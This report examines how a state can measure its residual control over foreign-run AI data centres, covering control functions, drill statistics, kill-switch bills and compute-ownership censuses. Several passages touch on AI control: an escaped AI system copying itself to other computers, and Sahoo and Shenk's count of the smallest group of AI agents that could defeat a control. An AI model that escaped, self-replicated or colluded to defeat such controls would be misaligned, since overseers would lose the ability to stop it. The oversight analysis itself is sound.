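# Measuring a state's remaining control over computing hardware on its territory

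## What does it mean for a state to control computing hardware?

An AI data centre is an industrial building full of chips designed for AI computation, where companies train AI models and run them for customers. It is subject to the law of the state where it stands, the host state, which can tax it, license it and send inspectors. But the chips often come from a foreign company, a second foreign company may run the site, and both may supply their software from abroad. It is much less clear what the host state could do with the machines if those companies or their home governments refused to cooperate.

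### The parts of an AI data centre

The bottom layer is the site, which consists of land, permits and a building that can cover several football fields. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments could regulate AI through its hardware, puts the cost of a large facility at up to several billion dollars. Some cloud companies build their own facilities, while others rent space from a specialised landlord that owns the building and keeps it powered and cool.

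The grid connection consists of a high-voltage line, a substation and transformers, usually with batteries and generators as backup. A domestic utility normally owns the line, and the landlord or the cloud company owns the equipment behind the meter. During AI training, thousands of chips work in step, so their power demand rises and falls together. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) describes swings fast and large enough to strain both the building's electrical system and the grid.

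Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat. Cruzes puts the practical limit of air cooling at roughly 20 to 30 kilowatts per rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. One server with eight Nvidia chips of the 2022–23 generation draws 10.2 kilowatts, so three in one rack reach that limit. Newer sites therefore pipe liquid to the chips, which requires additional pumps and chillers and sometimes a water permit.

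The machines use two kinds of network. Very fast links inside the building join thousands of chips into what is effectively one computer, and the company that runs the machines usually owns these links. Optical fibre, generally owned by telecoms companies, connects the building to the outside and carries customers' data and remote administrators' instructions.

The servers and accelerators come next. Accelerators are chips built for the parallel arithmetic of AI, such as graphics processing units (GPUs). The cloud company or its tenant usually owns the servers and accelerators, but the vendor that designed and sold them keeps a role through the software that runs on them. There are few vendors. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) names the US company Nvidia as the leader in GPU design, Taiwan's TSMC as the dominant manufacturer, and the Dutch company ASML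 as the only maker of the lithography machines that the most advanced chips require.

Firmware is low-level software that is stored on a device, starts it up and manages its basic functions. An accelerator usually accepts only firmware that the vendor has signed with a secret cryptographic key. A company can therefore own a chip outright and still be unable to replace its firmware.

The last part is the control plane, the management software that the operator (the company that runs the data centre day to day) uses to start and stop machines and assign them to users. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) contrast it with the data plane, which does the computing and moves data. Someone who can change the rules in the control plane can control the machines without owning them or being in the country.

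In a recent case, Malaysia had jurisdiction over a data centre throughout, but used its influence there to pass on a decision made by the US government. The data-centre company DayOne had rented 18 megawatts of capacity to Speedmatrix, a unit of the Singapore-based cloud company MegaSpeed. The US government put Speedmatrix on a trade blacklist that bars it from buying advanced chips. In the same month, it also tightened its rules on chip sales to third-party data centres in other countries (CyberScoop, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). On 24 November, Malaysia urged data-centre companies to cut links with seven blacklisted firms (Hürriyet Daily News, *Malaysia advises data centers to cut links with US blacklisted firms*, 2026). The advice covered hosting, leasing space and providing services (CNA, *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with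 US blacklisted firms*, 2026). Reuters then relayed a report, which it could not verify, that DayOne was ending the contracts (*DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, 2026).

### Authority and control

A state may have the right to give orders about a machine without being able to make it stop or start. The political scientist Stephen Krasner distinguishes authority, a mutually recognised right to do certain things, from control, the ability to get them done, by brute force if necessary, whether or not anyone recognises the right. Each can affect the other over time. A government's authority may weaken if it loses control for long enough, and a power that holds control may eventually gain some recognition.

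Krasner also distinguishes four meanings of sovereignty, which Yew, Creasey and colleagues (2026) apply to AI policy in *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*. International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states. Westphalian sovereignty means excluding outside actors from the authority structures on a state's territory. Both concern only authority. Interdependence sovereignty, the ability to regulate what crosses the border, concerns only control. Domestic sovereignty covers both how a state organises public authority and how effectively that authority controls what happens inside the country.

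A data centre can involve all four kinds of sovereignty at once. The host state can sign a hosting agreement with a foreign government because other states recognise it, which is a matter of international legal sovereignty. That agreement may give away some Westphalian sovereignty, for example by admitting foreign inspectors, much as the members of the European Union have used their standing as recognised states to bind themselves to a common court. The host exercises interdependence sovereignty when it checks imported accelerators at customs. Whether the government could halt the machines at short notice concerns only the control part of domestic sovereignty.

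Commercial use has further blurred the meaning of "sovereignty". Yew and colleagues note that companies now sell "sovereign" clouds, data centres and language models, and warn that this lets private suppliers define sovereignty on their own terms. A product with that label might well keep all its data inside the border, but the buyer would still need to find out who can switch the machines off.

Engineers make a similar division. Cruzes, who works on optical networks, distinguishes legal sovereignty (jurisdiction, compliance, formal ownership) from operational sovereignty, the ability to observe a system, make and check decisions about it, and act on them within physical limits. Sahoo and Shenk set a stricter test, under which a body has effective control over a function if it can form an accurate enough picture of the situation, issue an instruction that the system accepts as genuine, have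 it executed in time, and confirm the result with evidence that does not come entirely from the system under control. They call legal authority without these abilities "nominal control". They also observe that a state may have reliable control through a provider it does not own, so foreign ownership alone does not determine whether the state has control.

Iran's dispute over Starlink shows that a state can have authority over hardware without controlling it. Starlink is a satellite internet service whose users connect through small portable terminals, and Iran has not authorised it. The dispute has been before the Radio Regulations Board of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for radio spectrum, since March 2023, and the Board has repeatedly sided with Iran. According to the ITU's page *Provision of Starlink satellite services*, Iran told the Board that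 it had no equipment able to find every terminal on its territory. The Board found that Starlink can locate terminals and disable them remotely, and had recently disabled more than 2,500 in another area. Norway, which was responsible for the satellite filing, would not compel the operator without an explicit rule, and the United States argued that the Board was exceeding its mandate. At its 101st meeting, in 2026, the Board noted that there had been no progress in three years and concluded that it had no authority to suspend the frequencies. Iran filed another complaint in June 2026 (ITU, *Submission by the Administration of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2026).

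Iran may be partly to blame for the failure, since it had given the Board no details of its efforts to find the terminals. A terminal that fits in a bag is also far easier to hide than a data centre. Even so, a foreign company was able to switch the terminals off, while Iran had only the law on its side.

The positions were reversed in southern Ukraine in 2022, where Russian forces had occupied Kherson since early March with no recognised right to run its communications. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2022) carried a statement by Ukraine's communications agency that officers of Russia's National Guard had seized the office of the internet provider Status to force its employees to connect to the Crimean network. The agency called the seizure a violation of international law, and Russia had not commented.

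That account comes from one side of a war, but outside measurements support the general pattern. Cloudflare's *Tracking shifts in Internet connectivity in Kherson, Ukraine* shows that traffic for another local provider, Khersontelecom, passed through a Ukrainian network on 28 April and through the Russian networks Rostelecom and Miranda on 1 May. A system administrator from the Melitopol area told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that Russian forces were also destroying links to the rest of Ukraine and taking equipment from Ukrainian providers to strengthen the connection to Crimea. In an earlier case described by the network analysis company Kentik, the Ukrainian company Ukrtelecom reported on 24 September 2014 that its assets in Sevastopol had been forcibly seized and transferred to a new company. That company's network appeared in the global routing table the same day.

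The soldiers in Kherson had physical access to the equipment and, by the Ukrainian account, to the people who knew how to reconfigure it. Whoever seizes an AI data centre might find only the equipment, with nobody on site to coerce if the administrators work abroad.

### Why governments think they can govern compute

"Compute" means computing power and the hardware that supplies it. Training and running AI models also require data and algorithms, but these are easy to copy and hard to track. Hardware is physical, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make it governable.

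A large AI cluster is hard to miss on satellite images or in a utility's records. It uses tens of thousands of chips and as much electricity as tens of thousands of American households, and it needs heavy cooling and a large building. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could put one underground or inside another industrial plant. They also note that finding the building does not reveal which AI models run in it. To learn that, a regulator would need reports from the owner, who would have to distinguish AI work from everything else on the machines.

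Compute is also excludable, meaning that the holder of a chip can keep other people from using it. A chip can do only so much work at a time, so work for one user leaves less capacity for others. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm almost for free, and withdrawing the original does little to prevent further copying.

The third property is that compute is quantifiable. An inspector with access to the server hall can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and communication bandwidth. Lehdonvirta and colleagues caution that computing power is not a uniform commodity, because a chip that excels at one task may do poorly at another. They also caution that outsiders may be unable to get the numbers, because cloud companies treat the quantity of GPUs at each location as highly confidential. None of the ten experts they interviewed could or would give a concrete figure.

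The fourth property is a concentrated supply chain. It strengthens the other three, since a regulator has only a handful of companies to watch.

It seems to follow that a state can act on the hardware on its territory. Lehdonvirta and colleagues reason that a state will struggle to enforce its laws on computers abroad, and other states may contest the attempt, so states with territorial jurisdiction over the machines are better placed to impose their rules. Hosting compute might also give some influence over AI to states that have neither the leading developers nor a large market.

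This step assumes that the state possesses the chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing hardware is excludable because whoever possesses a chip also arranges its network connection and could, in the crudest case, unplug the network or the power. But by possessor they mean the chip's owner or a cloud company. A host state must first get into that position through a court order, a utility that follows instructions, or the police. Even then, unplugging the machines denies them to everyone, including the state, and doesn't let the state choose what they compute or keep them running once the foreign engineers have left.

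### Residual control and its five functions

Residual control is what the host state can still make the hardware do, or stop it doing, when named outsiders refuse to help or oppose it. The state's control may look complete while the operator obeys local courts and the vendor ships updates, but residual control includes only what would remain if that cooperation ended. It is a measure of the state's ability, regardless of how well the state uses it.

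In a hypothetical example, a data centre draws 50 megawatts and holds 30,000 accelerators, eight in each of its 3,750 servers. A foreign operator owns the machines and runs the control plane, and the engineers with administrator access work at its headquarters abroad. A foreign vendor designed the accelerators and signs their firmware. The host state's utility supplies the electricity, domestic telecoms companies own the fibre up to the border, and most of the on-site technicians are local residents.

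The figures are realistic for Nvidia chips of the 2022–23 generation. At 10.2 kilowatts each, 3,750 servers draw about 38 megawatts, which leaves 12 megawatts for cooling, storage and networking. Newer accelerators each need more power, so a site with the same power supply would hold fewer of them.

A government might want to do five different things with this hardware. Each is a control function.

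| Control function | What the state can do if it has it | At the invented site |
|---|---|---|
| Locate | Know where the hardware is | Account for all 30,000 accelerators and notice if some leave |
| Observe | Know what the hardware is doing | Tell whether the machines are training a model, serving customers or idle, and for whom |
| Direct | Decide what work the hardware does | Give a public hospital priority, or shut out one banned customer while the rest carry on |
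| Stop | Halt the work and keep it halted | End one job, or shut down the whole site |
| Sustain | Keep the hardware running | Have the machines still working weeks after the operator and the vendor have withdrawn |

Sahoo and Shenk use a similar list: observe, allocate, restrict, terminate and recover. Allocating and restricting both fall under "direct" here, and terminating is the same as stopping. Recovering from a failure is only part of sustaining a data centre. Their list has no counterpart to "locate", but Iran's experience justifies including it, because a state can hardly act on machines it has not found.

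A state may hold some of these functions and lack others. At the hypothetical site, the government could probably stop everything by ordering its utility to open a breaker, even if it could not direct any of the servers. Control also depends on which outsiders refuse to cooperate, and how. If only the vendor refuses to help, updates and spare parts stop arriving, but the operator's engineers keep the machines running. If the operator turns hostile, its engineers could lock all local technicians out of the control plane before government officials reached the site.

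## How can control be stated so that it can be measured?

Suppose the host state's energy minister announces that the state controls the 50-megawatt data centre in the example. The foreign operator then ignores an order to halt a customer's job, and officials take two days to stop it. The minister can still claim that the state was in control, since the job did stop. Nobody can prove otherwise, because the minister never said what the state could do or how fast.

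Real proposals are often more precise than that. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, names some actions and a class of systems. It would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the bill covers models that cost $100 million or more to train.

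Critics find such proposals incomplete. Frazier (2026) argues in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would act, what they would shut off and when. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) complain in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that current proposals address who should decide to stop a system but neglect how anyone would do it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of control mechanisms in hardware, finds that drafters of policies relying on these mechanisms assume they are feasible without demonstrating it.

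### The six parts of a control specification

Sahoo and Shenk propose stating claims of control as a control specification, σ = (f, W, T, L, F, E), where f is a control function, W is a class of workloads, T is a deadline, L is a follow-up interval during which the effect must last, F is a family of failure scenarios, and E is a standard of evidence. They consider a government whose computing infrastructure is run by AI agents, but they intend the form equally for a regulator dealing with a compute provider.

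For the data centre in the example, the minister's claim could be restated to say that within 60 minutes of an order, no job runs on any of the 30,000 accelerators, and none runs for the next 30 days, even if the operator resists and the site switches to its own generators. Government inspectors must be able to confirm this with their own instruments. A single job still running at minute 61 would refute the claim. These figures are invented.

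The government has to declare in advance that it regards the function as indispensable. Otherwise officials who failed a drill could say they had never needed the function.

How hard a function is can depend on the class of workloads. Officials can stop everything on the site by cutting the electricity, but to stop one customer's jobs on 800 accelerators while a hospital's jobs continue, they need somebody who can use the control plane. By contrast, sustaining jobs on 800 accelerators is easier than sustaining them on 30,000.

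The deadline should depend on the harm. A dispute over an unpaid fine can wait for weeks, whereas an AI system that is copying itself to other computers might be gone in minutes. Officials also have to decide when the clock starts. Colgan and colleagues find that US officials could not lawfully cut the power to an escaped AI system fast enough, and that they would realistically have to go to court if companies did not act voluntarily. If the clock starts only when the utility receives its instructions, the measurement leaves out the time in court.

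The follow-up interval matters because management software often restarts interrupted jobs automatically, and an engineer abroad could restart them on purpose. Sahoo and Shenk conclude that a stop lasts only if the state also constrains the ability to restart jobs.

### Which failures the state must survive

Each failure scenario is a set of things that go wrong together. In one scenario, the operator refuses to cooperate and locks local technicians out. In another, the operator cooperates but the utility cannot open its breaker. The state might survive the first by having the utility cut the power and the police shut down the generators, and the second by having the operator's engineers halt the jobs. Sahoo and Shenk accept different paths for different scenarios, as long as every scenario has one that works. Officials must therefore know which path to use in each scenario. They must also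 test combinations, because a state that survives both scenarios separately could fail if the operator refuses to cooperate when the utility cannot open its breaker.

A path counts as independent only if none of the failures in the scenario disables it and the opposing party cannot alter, block, impersonate or revoke any part of it. The same conditions apply to whatever the path relies on, such as electricity, staff and login systems. A government terminal for halting jobs would not be independent if officials logged in through the operator's identity system, since the operator could cancel their accounts.

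A favourable result can be misleading if the list of failures is incomplete. The Texas grid operator has contracts with power plants that can start without outside electricity and restore the grid after a blackout, and its simulations confirmed that it had enough of them. Most of these plants run on natural gas. *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability in the Texas Interconnection* (2023), a study by NERC and FERC, the US federal energy regulator, notes in a footnote that the gas supply was never interrupted in the simulations. Yet some of the plants had been unavailable during the winter storm of February 2021, according to FERC. The study recommends looking for single points of failure and, for plants that can burn a second fuel, running start-up tests entirely on that fuel.

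Backup power is just as easy to overlook when testing control over an AI data centre. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which on-site power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. A minister who tested only the utility's breaker would therefore learn little about whether the accelerators would stop.

### What counts as evidence

If the operator's dashboard is the only evidence that the machines have stopped, the state is relying on the party it is supposed to be able to overrule. Sahoo and Shenk suggest reporting what fraction of the evidence depends on the party under test. Shared staff, power supplies and networks also count as dependence. A meter at the substation is independent of the operator, but it would read zero even if on-site generators were still powering the servers, so inspectors would also need to measure the generators' output.

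When a drug trial reports no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply when an inspector reports "no jobs running" after ten minutes with the operator's dashboard.

The table gives one possible specification for each control function, with Sahoo and Shenk's corresponding term in brackets. Locating applies to machines, so its class is a set of accelerators. For sustaining, the deadline is the longest interruption the state will accept.

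| Control function | Required result | Deadline | Must last | Failures to survive | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locate (no counterpart) | Account for all 30,000 accelerators | 48 hours | 1 year, with any loss noticed within a week | Operator withholds its inventory | Inspectors' own count of serial numbers |
| Observe (observe) | Identify every customer that is training a model | 24 hours | 90 days | Operator falsifies its logs | Records that the operator cannot edit |
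| Direct (allocate, restrict) | Shut out one banned customer while the others carry on | 4 hours | 90 days | Operator's headquarters refuses | Inspectors' attempts to run jobs from the banned account |
| Stop (terminate) | No job on any accelerator | 60 minutes | 30 days | Operator resists and generators start | Meters on the grid and generator feeds |
| Sustain (recover, in part) | Keep a hospital's service running on 800 accelerators | 1 hour | 60 days | Operator and vendor both withdraw | Hospital's own log of answered requests |

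### Five quantities to report

A drill produces more information than a pass or a fail, and most of the useful quantities follow directly from the specification. One is the share of hardware covered, which follows from the class of workloads. Suppose the operator's register lists 29,400 accelerators and all of them stop on time, but inspectors walking through the hall find another 75 servers, with 600 accelerators, still running. Coverage is 100 percent by the register, but the true figure is 98 percent. Sahoo and Shenk would fail the drill, because they count a partial shutdown as a failure and never score against the operator's register alone. Publishing both the verdict and the percentage makes sense, since 600 missed accelerators call for a different remedy than 20,000.

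The time to effect runs until the last machine in the class has complied. Averages can hide a missed deadline. If eleven drills take 20 minutes each and a twelfth takes five hours, the average is about 43 minutes, which is within a 60-minute limit even though the state missed that limit once. The report should therefore give every time, or at least the longest.

Duration is harder to measure, because drills end early. If inspectors let the operator restart after six hours, they have shown only that the stop can last six hours, not the full 30 days. The state cannot run the full drill every month, because twelve drills would keep the site shut down for 360 days. It would probably have to practise the first hours often and the full period rarely, perhaps on one part of the site, and report the two results separately.

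The fourth quantity is the success rate in drills. The fifth is the smallest number of outside parties that could block the function by refusing to cooperate. The state can work this out without a drill. Sahoo and Shenk define a similar number for AI agents, as the size of the smallest group that can defeat a control. To find the number for companies, officials list every path by which they could exercise the function and the outsiders each path depends on. They then find the smallest group that includes at least one outsider from every path.

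At first, the only path for the hospital's service runs through the operator's control plane, so the operator alone can defeat the service and the number of refusals needed is one. The state then pays a domestic company to keep a second control plane ready. If both control planes need a software licence that the vendor renews every month, the number is still one, because the vendor's refusal blocks both paths. If the licence could not be withdrawn for a year, the domestic path would need no outsider for the 60 days in the specification, and no number of refusals could defeat the service in that time.

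If the state had instead hired a second foreign company, with the same long licence for both paths, the number would be two. But if both companies answer to the same foreign government, a single order from it could block both paths. Sahoo and Shenk allow for a separate count by shared source of failure, and a state should report that as well. Neither count measures how likely a refusal is. Sahoo and Shenk also keep the five quantities as separate results, and whether to add them together is a question for the combined assessment.

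### What twelve clean drills show

If a state runs only twelve drills, a fairly unreliable procedure could succeed in all of them by luck, so an observed success rate of 100 percent may overstate its reliability. If the drills are independent and each has the same probability p of failing, the probability of twelve successes in a row is (1 − p)¹², which is still about 5 percent when p is 22 percent.

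A run of drills without a failure puts an upper limit on the procedure's likely failure rate. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, written for small medical trials, gives this limit as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95 percent confidence, after n trials with no bad event. For twelve drills the limit is 22.1 percent, so a procedure that passes all twelve could still fail more than one time in five. One failure among the twelve would raise the limit to about 34 percent.

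| Drills without a failure | Highest failure rate still compatible (95% confidence) | Time needed at one drill a month |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 3 months |
| 12 | 22% | 1 year |
| 29 | 10% | almost 2½ years |
| 59 | 5% | almost 5 years |
| 299 | 1% | almost 25 years |

A well-known shortcut, 3/n, gives 25 percent for twelve drills, which is a little too high. It works better above about 30.

The formula also tends to give too favourable a result, because real drills are seldom independent. The same crew may practise the same procedure on the same servers twelve times without encountering the fault that would make it fail. If the state instead spreads twelve drills over four failure scenarios, it has only three for each, and three clean drills are consistent with a failure rate as high as 63 percent in any one scenario. Sahoo and Shenk ask evaluators to report results by type of scenario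 and to calculate intervals that take this grouping into account. Hardware and software also change, so drills run before a major update to the control plane are weaker evidence about the updated system.

### Drills that everyone expects

Running more drills doesn't help much if the people being tested know what is coming. In June 2003, guards at Y-12, a site in Tennessee where the US Department of Energy (DOE) makes nuclear weapon components, defended it against four simulated attacks. Computer simulations had predicted that they would decisively lose two. They won all four, which made the site manager suspicious. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Protective Force Performance Test Improprieties* (2004) found that two of the guards had watched the simulations of all four attacks the day before. Both denied that this had affected their actions, but the inspectors judged the results tainted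 and unreliable.

Several current and former guards told the inspectors that such things had gone on since the mid-1980s. They said managers had revealed which building and wall the attackers would choose, swapped in the best-prepared guards, and kept others armed on stand-by to join in. The inspectors found this testimony compelling but had no documents to support it, and two employees of the security contractor denied leaking anything. The contractor also helped plan the tests its own guards took. In 2012, after a security breach at Y-12, guards received a knowledge test and its answers in advance, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Special Report*.

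An operator that knows the date of a drill can improve its result without breaking any rule. It can put its best engineers on shift, postpone risky maintenance and make sure that somebody answers the phone. The drill then measures how well the procedure works when the operator has prepared for it.

European bank supervisors have a partial answer. Large banks must undergo simulated cyberattacks on their live systems at least every three years. Under the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide* (2025), the staff who defend those systems, who can include employees of the bank's technology suppliers, do not know that a test is under way. Only a small control team inside the bank knows, and it may tell the defenders only if the official overseeing the test agrees. At the data centre, the state could similarly inform one or two of the operator's executives but not its engineers.

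An unannounced drill gives engineers no time to prepare, but they still want to obey the order. A hostile operator would use the same skills and passwords to keep the machines running despite the order. Sahoo and Shenk call control exposed if, in some scenario, the state has no independent path, even if the operator obeys every valid order today. Such a state could pass 299 cooperative drills, but the 1 percent limit would apply only to cooperative drills. To test its control when an operator refuses, the state has to give someone the operator's access and the job of resisting, or cut the operator off. The design of disconnection tests has to address how to do this safely.

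### Can anyone measure sovereignty?

A lawyer might object that sovereignty can't be measured, because it is a political status that a state has because other states recognise it, and recognition has no degrees. Iran had the same right to license satellite terminals even when it could not find them. On this view, a coverage of 98 percent has nothing to do with sovereignty, and a government that publishes such figures invites others to treat it as less than a full state.

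The lawyer is right about status, but the specification does not measure it. Sahoo and Shenk take as given which authorities are entitled to give the order, and a drill tests only whether anything happens once they give it. In occupied Kherson, the Russian forces might have scored higher than Ukraine's government. That result would accurately describe who could reroute the traffic, though it would be absurd as a ranking of sovereignty in the lawyer's sense.

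Much of the current debate about "sovereign AI" is about a state's capacity rather than its recognition, so it is unfortunate that the same word is used for both. Cruzes writes that operational sovereignty is not absolute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that policymakers lack terms for partial sovereignty and should stop treating the choice as one between fully sovereign and fully open systems. Both treat sovereignty as a matter of degree, which makes sense for control, since a state can partly control a data centre. It is hard to see what partial recognition would mean for one.

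Physical measurements can also fail to show who controls the hardware. *Sustainability-Constrained Workload Orchestration for Sovereign AI Infrastructure* (2026) defines a region's sovereign AI capacity as the set of workloads that it could run within its limits on power, carbon intensity, water and network delay. Software can calculate this capacity from live readings, but the paper acknowledges that the region may be unable to use it if outsiders own or govern the machines. *Sovereign 2.0* (2026) similarly argues that location matters but does not settle questions of authority, evidence, recovery and trust.

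Another objection is that the choice of what to test is political. A government that wants a good result can make the test easy by setting a deadline of a week or leaving the vendor's refusal off the list of failures. The specification cannot prevent this, but if the government publishes it before the drills, an opposition party or a foreign partner can see how easy the test was.

The test also leaves out bargaining power. A state with a large market can threaten to fine the operator or bar it from that market, and that threat may be why the operator has never refused an order. A small state without that leverage could get the same drill results. Leverage makes a refusal less likely, but the specification covers what the state can do if the operator refuses anyway, for example because its home government has threatened it with something worse.

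## What do counts of location, ownership and chip origin show?

Researchers who compare dozens of countries cannot run drills in each country's data centres, so they rely on public information about where AI hardware is, which companies own or run it, and who designed the chips. Most published figures on "compute sovereignty" come from counts based on this information. These counts help identify which foreign governments might be able to interfere with a data centre, but they are much weaker evidence of what the host state could do about it.

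### Counting cloud regions

In October 2023, Lehdonvirta and colleagues made the first attempt to map the GPUs that anybody can rent from a large cloud company. These companies divide their services into cloud regions, each a cluster of connected data centres named after a nearby city, and tell customers which chips each region offers. The researchers collected this information from the websites and customer interfaces of Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. They found 187 regions in 39 countries. Of these, 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the Nvidia models they looked for. China had 27 of those 101 regions and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the other 28 countries combined.

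They then sorted countries by their best chip. Seventeen countries, including the United States and China, offered Nvidia's A100 or H100, the chips on the list best suited to training AI. The researchers called this group the "Compute North". Another 13, the "Compute South", had only the older V100, which is better suited to running finished models. The rest of the world made up the "Compute Desert".

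This method counts a region with a few dozen GPUs the same as one with tens of thousands. Experts interviewed for the study thought that US regions probably had more chips of any given type, so the count may understate the gap. The method also leaves out private clusters and government supercomputers. Finland had no GPU region in the census and was therefore placed in the desert, although the European supercomputer LUMI, in the Finnish town of Kajaani, has 11,912 AMD GPUs.

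The first census did not cover the nationality of the cloud companies, which Lehdonvirta and colleagues named as an important question for later research. In a second census, *AI Compute Sovereignty*, the same three researchers (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) ask how much AI compute a country has on its territory and which countries the data centre owners and accelerator vendors come from. Their sample covers nine cloud companies with about 70 percent of the global market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they added the European companies Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud to the original six and found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which had accelerators.

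| Question | Countries that pass | The invented 50-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|
| Is there AI compute on the territory? | 33, of which 24 have chips suitable for training | Yes, if its operator is one of the nine companies |
| Does a domestic company run it? | The US, China and "a handful of European countries" | No |
| Do the accelerators come from a domestic vendor? | The US and China | No |

The last row comes from Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, which summarizes the Oxford data and adds that US chipmakers supply over 95 percent of the world's AI accelerators. If that figure comes from the census, it must be a share of locations, because the researchers did not count chips. For the first row, The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded from global AI* gives 32 countries and Deloitte gives 34, perhaps because some people count Hong Kong separately.

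Most countries drop out at the second step, ownership. The Decoder reports that US companies run 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. According to ITPro's figures, 26 regions are in the United States and 22 are in China, which leaves 84 elsewhere. US or Chinese companies must run at least 78 of those 84, because European companies run only six regions in total.

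This result is partly due to the choice of companies. The sample includes only three European companies, so at most three European countries could pass a strictly national test of ownership, however many local cloud companies they have. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge, in a passage that ITPro quotes, that smaller local companies outside the census may contribute meaningfully to their home markets.

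Which of the three levels is relevant depends on what a government wants, so Hawkins and colleagues do not name one as correct. A health ministry that fears a broken undersea cable might care mostly about location. The vendor's nationality probably matters more to a government that expects an export ban. Attracting data centres makes the supply of compute more secure, but the centres use electricity, water and land.

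### Weighting by investment

Counting regions gives every site equal weight. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) instead weight data centres by reported cost. They searched for projects in 193 countries and found 775 in 123 of them, all outside the United States, with about $360 billion of existing and planned investment. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024.

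They first asked an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", then checked the original news articles, government announcements and industry reports by hand. For each project they recorded more than 20 variables, including the year, the cost, the owners and funders, the intended use, any delays, and the nationality of every company involved. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

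| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Domestic company in any other country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

US companies have a much larger share of the investment than of the projects because they run the expensive ones. Suppose the invented site cost $1.5 billion and the host state also has nine government server rooms that cost $5 million each. Foreign companies then run 10 percent of the country's data centres by number and 97 percent by investment. The investment share gives a better idea of who runs the country's computing power.

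The 48 percent figure for the US share is uncertain mainly because the operators in the last row of the table are unknown. The share would be 48 percent if none of them were American and 84 percent if all of them were. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75 percent. Many of the unknown cases may be planned data centres that have not yet announced an operator.

Richardson and colleagues also say that foreign companies operate about 53 percent of the investment. That appears to be the sum of the US and Chinese shares, but most of the Chinese share is inside China, where those companies are domestic. An appendix to the 2025 version of *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* puts Chinese companies' share outside China at 1 percent. Using that figure, the foreign share would be about 49 percent, and the domestic share about 15 percent instead of 11.

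Richardson and colleagues estimate that the US government might be able to claim jurisdiction over 76 percent of the world's computing capacity. They add the 54 percent located in the United States to 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. This sum mixes two measures, because the 54 percent is a share of capacity at hyperscale data centres (the largest cloud sites), taken from a Synergy Research Group release, and the 48 percent is a share of announced spending. They call the result a rough approximation and warn that it may be too high, because public data on Chinese investment are scarce.

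Measures of dependence on US companies also vary with the roles counted. AI projects operated by US companies account for 56 percent of investment in AI projects, but those in which US companies have any role, whether as operator, owner, funder or hardware supplier, account for 93 percent. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used US designs. A government could cite 56 percent as its "dependence on US companies" if it worries about who runs the machines, or 93 percent if it worries about future chip deliveries.

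### Counting government projects

A third approach counts what governments say they are building. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, keeps a Sovereign AI Index of projects that have material public funding and an explicit link to national strategic interests. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) counts 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, 41 of them new that year. Forty percent of the countries have only one project.

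About three-fifths of the projects concern infrastructure, and the others concern models or data. CNAS's index, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, reports that 63 percent of the infrastructure and model projects disclose a foreign partner. Four-fifths of those have a US partner, so about half of the infrastructure and model projects involve a US company. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. CNAS concludes that a national data centre may free a country from US cloud companies but shifts its dependence to another layer of US technology.

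The number of sovereign AI projects is a good measure of political interest but a poor measure of control. The index lists Abu Dhabi's Sovereign AI Cloud and France's Adastra2, and each adds one to the count. The US company Oracle operates the Abu Dhabi project, whose hardware includes more than 4,000 Nvidia accelerators. A French public computing centre operates Adastra2, which has 112 accelerators from the US company AMD. If Oracle withdrew, Abu Dhabi would have to find another operator, whereas France already has its own.

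These two entries also suggest that money may be a poor proxy for computing power. Abu Dhabi's listed budget is $3.54 billion, about 134 times that of Adastra2, for about 36 times as many accelerators. The chips differ, but Abu Dhabi's budget works out at almost $900,000 per accelerator, so it probably pays for much besides hardware. CNAS warns that its spending totals combine announced plans, signed contracts and money already spent. Its figures for foreign partners may also be incomplete, since a project that names no foreign partner may still have one.

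CSET, in its case for "partial sovereignty", describes such mixtures by why a state wants sovereign AI and which layers of technology it builds at home. The main motives are national interest, technological sovereignty and soft power, and the layers range from energy and chips to models and applications. India, for example, develops its own language models but depends on US companies for GPUs and much of its cloud computing. Singapore combines US and Chinese technology while keeping control of governance, data and applications.

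CSET has applied this approach to only five countries, and it gives no scores, unlike the European Union's framework for scoring cloud services. CSET's approach also does not define how much domestic technology a layer needs to count as sovereign, so two analysts could disagree.

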